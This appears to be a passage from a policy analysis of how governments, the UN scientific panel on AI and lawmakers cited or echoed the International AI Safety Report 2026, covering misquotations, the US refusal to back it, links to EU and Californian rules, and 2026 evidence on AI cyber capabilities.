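Vaishnaw's statement and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) are more specific than most official texts. The department wrongly dates its page February 2025, a year before the 2026 report existed. The table compares these two texts and two of the British citations with what the report's writers or the Chair's office had written.

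| Who cited the report | Official wording | Original | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle, February 2025 | We must consider "the possibility" that risks will come "from the models themselves" | Some experts find loss of control implausible and others find it likely, but they agree that current systems cannot cause it | "Possibility" survives. The disagreement and the reassurance about current systems disappear |
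| A member of the Lords, February 2026 | AI capabilities are improving "more quickly than anticipated" | Capabilities "have continued to improve rapidly", but performance remains "jagged" | The unevenness disappears, and a comparison with expectations appears |
| Australian department, 2026 | There is increasing evidence of "real-world harms", and people can use AI "to facilitate cyberattacks" | Attackers use AI, but it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks | The uncertainty disappears, and evidence of use becomes evidence of harm |
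| Vaishnaw, February 2026 | Risk management frameworks are "still immature", with "significant evidence gaps" | Companies define thresholds differently and rarely make them quantitative, and there are no standardised external audits | The meaning survives |

Only the Australian row concerns biological or cyber misuse, and its claim is very general. The department gives one example for each of the report's three types of risk, and its example of malicious use is cyberattacks. Its page therefore does not mention biological weapons, although the 2026 report lists the companies' new biological safeguards among the year's key developments.

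The department also adds advice of its own. After noting that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, it describes a "further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. This sentence comes straight after a summary of the report's scenarios for AI progress, so readers may take the advice as one of the report's findings. The advice itself is one few people would object to, and a government is free to draw its own conclusions.

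The Australian wording comes closest to changing the meaning. Attackers do use AI, and some of them have caused harm. But the department indicates that AI is making cyberattacks worse, while the International AI Safety Report calls this uncertain in its Key Information box. The discrepancy comes partly from the report itself, because its section text also contains a sentence that supports the department.

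Vaishnaw repeated the report's doubts about company frameworks and praised "dangerous capability thresholds", the test results at which a developer promises to act. Although the minister understood the report well, the declaration that governments endorsed in India two weeks later does not include any thresholds.

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also covered the 2026 report. It said the report makes no specific policy recommendations and quoted Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, on the need for policymakers to understand the situation better. The coverage is not a statement of Chinese policy.

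### The United States

The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the panel for the 2025 report, but nobody for the final list in 2026. When the 2026 report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said American officials had commented on earlier drafts.

The US government gave no public reason at the time, and the Commerce Department did not answer questions from the press. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been leaving international bodies and agreements in general, since it withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

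The New Delhi declaration is weak evidence against the second explanation. The United States endorsed it 16 days after the report came out, so it was still willing to endorse some joint texts about AI. But the declaration is voluntary and describes no specific danger, so endorsing it committed the government to almost nothing. Neither explanation has enough support to be stated as fact.

It is also unclear what refusing to sign means, because the report does not represent the views of any government. The United States could have stayed on the panel and published its objections, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024. Readers would then have known whether it disputed the sentences on biological weapons, company safety frameworks or something else.

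The United States has now declined to be associated with the report's findings. Its absence matters more than most countries' would because its government is the best placed to act on the findings. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

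This affects the report's standing more than its content. American academics still helped write and advise on the 2026 report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still reviewed it. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, also sit on the UN panel, though in a personal capacity. The US government has not left all such discussions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as taking part at working level in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026.

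### Codes and laws

The most visible links between the report and legal duties are the people involved in both. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who later advised on planning the 2026 report, were chair and vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025, about six months after the 2025 report.

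The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act gives those companies extra duties because their models may create risks for society as a whole. The chapter is therefore much closer to a binding rule than anything in the report, which is not allowed to recommend specific policies. That restriction applies only to the report's text, so Bengio could summarise the evidence in the report and help draft duties under a separate mandate.

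This helps because people who know the evidence are less likely to base rules on a misunderstanding. But it also makes the report's influence very hard to measure, because Bengio would have brought much the same knowledge and opinions to the working group without the report. To credit the report with a particular duty, someone would need a citation or drafting record that connects the two.

California is a similar case. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, a group of experts drew up principles for a new law. They published them in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Both lead writers have belonged to the international report's writing group, and Percy Liang was a senior adviser to both projects. The California report's recommendations informed the final provisions of SB 53, the state's law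 on the most advanced models.

The Californian experts also drew on some of the same kind of evidence. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reported that they saw more evidence of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks than when they had published their draft in March, including "capability jumps" that developers had reported. The Californian and international reports have writers in common and both depend heavily on what AI companies publish, so a legislator who treated them as two separate warnings about biological weapons would overestimate how much the second adds.

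### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" resembles that of the International AI Safety Report. The panel covers far more subjects than the report, including education, farming and children's rights, but the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI.

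The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report of July 2026 considers the use of biological weapons by "non-State actors" but treats anything in the military domain as outside the panel's mandate. It therefore offers no assessment to a government worried about another country's weapons programme.

The panel lists biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It says studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered biological agents, but the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

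The second claim is sound, but the first is too strong, and the panel cites no study for it in that entry. The best public experiment, the laboratory trial of 153 novices published about five months earlier, found no significant benefit from AI in completing the work. Other studies support a narrower claim about planning and laboratory knowledge. "Deploying" has even less support, since nobody has published a test of whether AI helps people release a biological agent.

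The panel is much more specific about hacking, because it could use evidence from after the 2026 report's cut-off. It devotes a box to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and the flaws that such models found in widely used software:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let a remote attacker crash a machine with two badly formed packets of data
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a part of the code that automated tools had already run five million times without noticing it
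- a set of already published flaws in Linux, which a model turned into a reliable way for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer.

These examples are better evidence of real hacking ability than the 77% figure in the 2026 report, because nobody had planted the flaws. The box also includes CyberGym, a test in which AI agents have to reproduce known flaws in real software. The best score on its 1,507 tasks rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but attackers need this skill to exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

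The panel also makes a summarising mistake, reporting a "1,000% surge" in the monthly discovery of flaws in the Firefox browser when the figures it cites show an increase of at least 1,300%. Security fixes rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

Neither the cyber box nor the entry on biological misuse cites the International AI Safety Report. The panel cites the 2026 report elsewhere, mostly on general matters such as the weakness of current governance. One citation supports the panel's claim that someone may use an open model, once it is released, for the "automated generation of sophisticated malware".

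The UN panel's report also borrows the evidence dilemma but omits the 2026 report's warning that acting early can do harm. In the UN version, governments must either decide with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. When the panel published its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres concluded that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act "without delay", according to Xinhua. He is entitled to make that political judgement, which both scientific panels had carefully avoided.

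Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a different kind of overstatement when he described the realities in the panel's report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside" in a UN press release. The panel reviewed published research and did not repeat the tests. The panel warns in its report that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluations, and that assurance depends mostly on "developer goodwill".

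The panel's independence has also come into question. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close links to donors who had helped to finance the AI companies it assesses. These reported links are a reason to want the panel to name the source of every claim about a company's model, though they do not show that any finding is wrong.

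Governments now have two scientific reviews. The same person chairs or co-chairs both, and one cites the other, so officials should not count a statement that appears in both as two independent findings. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence says its next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. It can publish shorter briefs before then.

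### Cyber-capable models in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, four months after the 2026 report's evidence cut-off. Governments that had to respond to the new model could use the report for background, but not to find out what the model could do.

The UK had its own test results within weeks, because its AI Security Institute tested both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network. British ministers were already used to relying on the institute. When asked about AI and weapons of mass destruction, a minister referred Parliament to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister added that the technology department does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in other departments' areas of responsibility. The International AI Safety Report does not set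 thresholds for dangerous capabilities either.

The British government had its own tests, but they did not quickly change its policy. In April 2026, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from 28 April, began with the government's existing view that, for nearly all AI systems, regulators should step in where people use them. That approach suits a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it is harder to apply to a model that can find flaws in most of the world's software, because the regulator may not know who is using the model until after an attack.

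The UK also needs a company's consent to check its claims through the institute's tests, a limit that ministers rarely mention. Narayan told Parliament in 2025 that the institute evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers.

Many advanced economies, and most countries overall, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Their officials need a summary such as the International AI Safety Report much more than British ministers do. But they also suffer most when it goes out of date, because until the next edition they have to rely on what AI companies and a few foreign institutes choose to publish.
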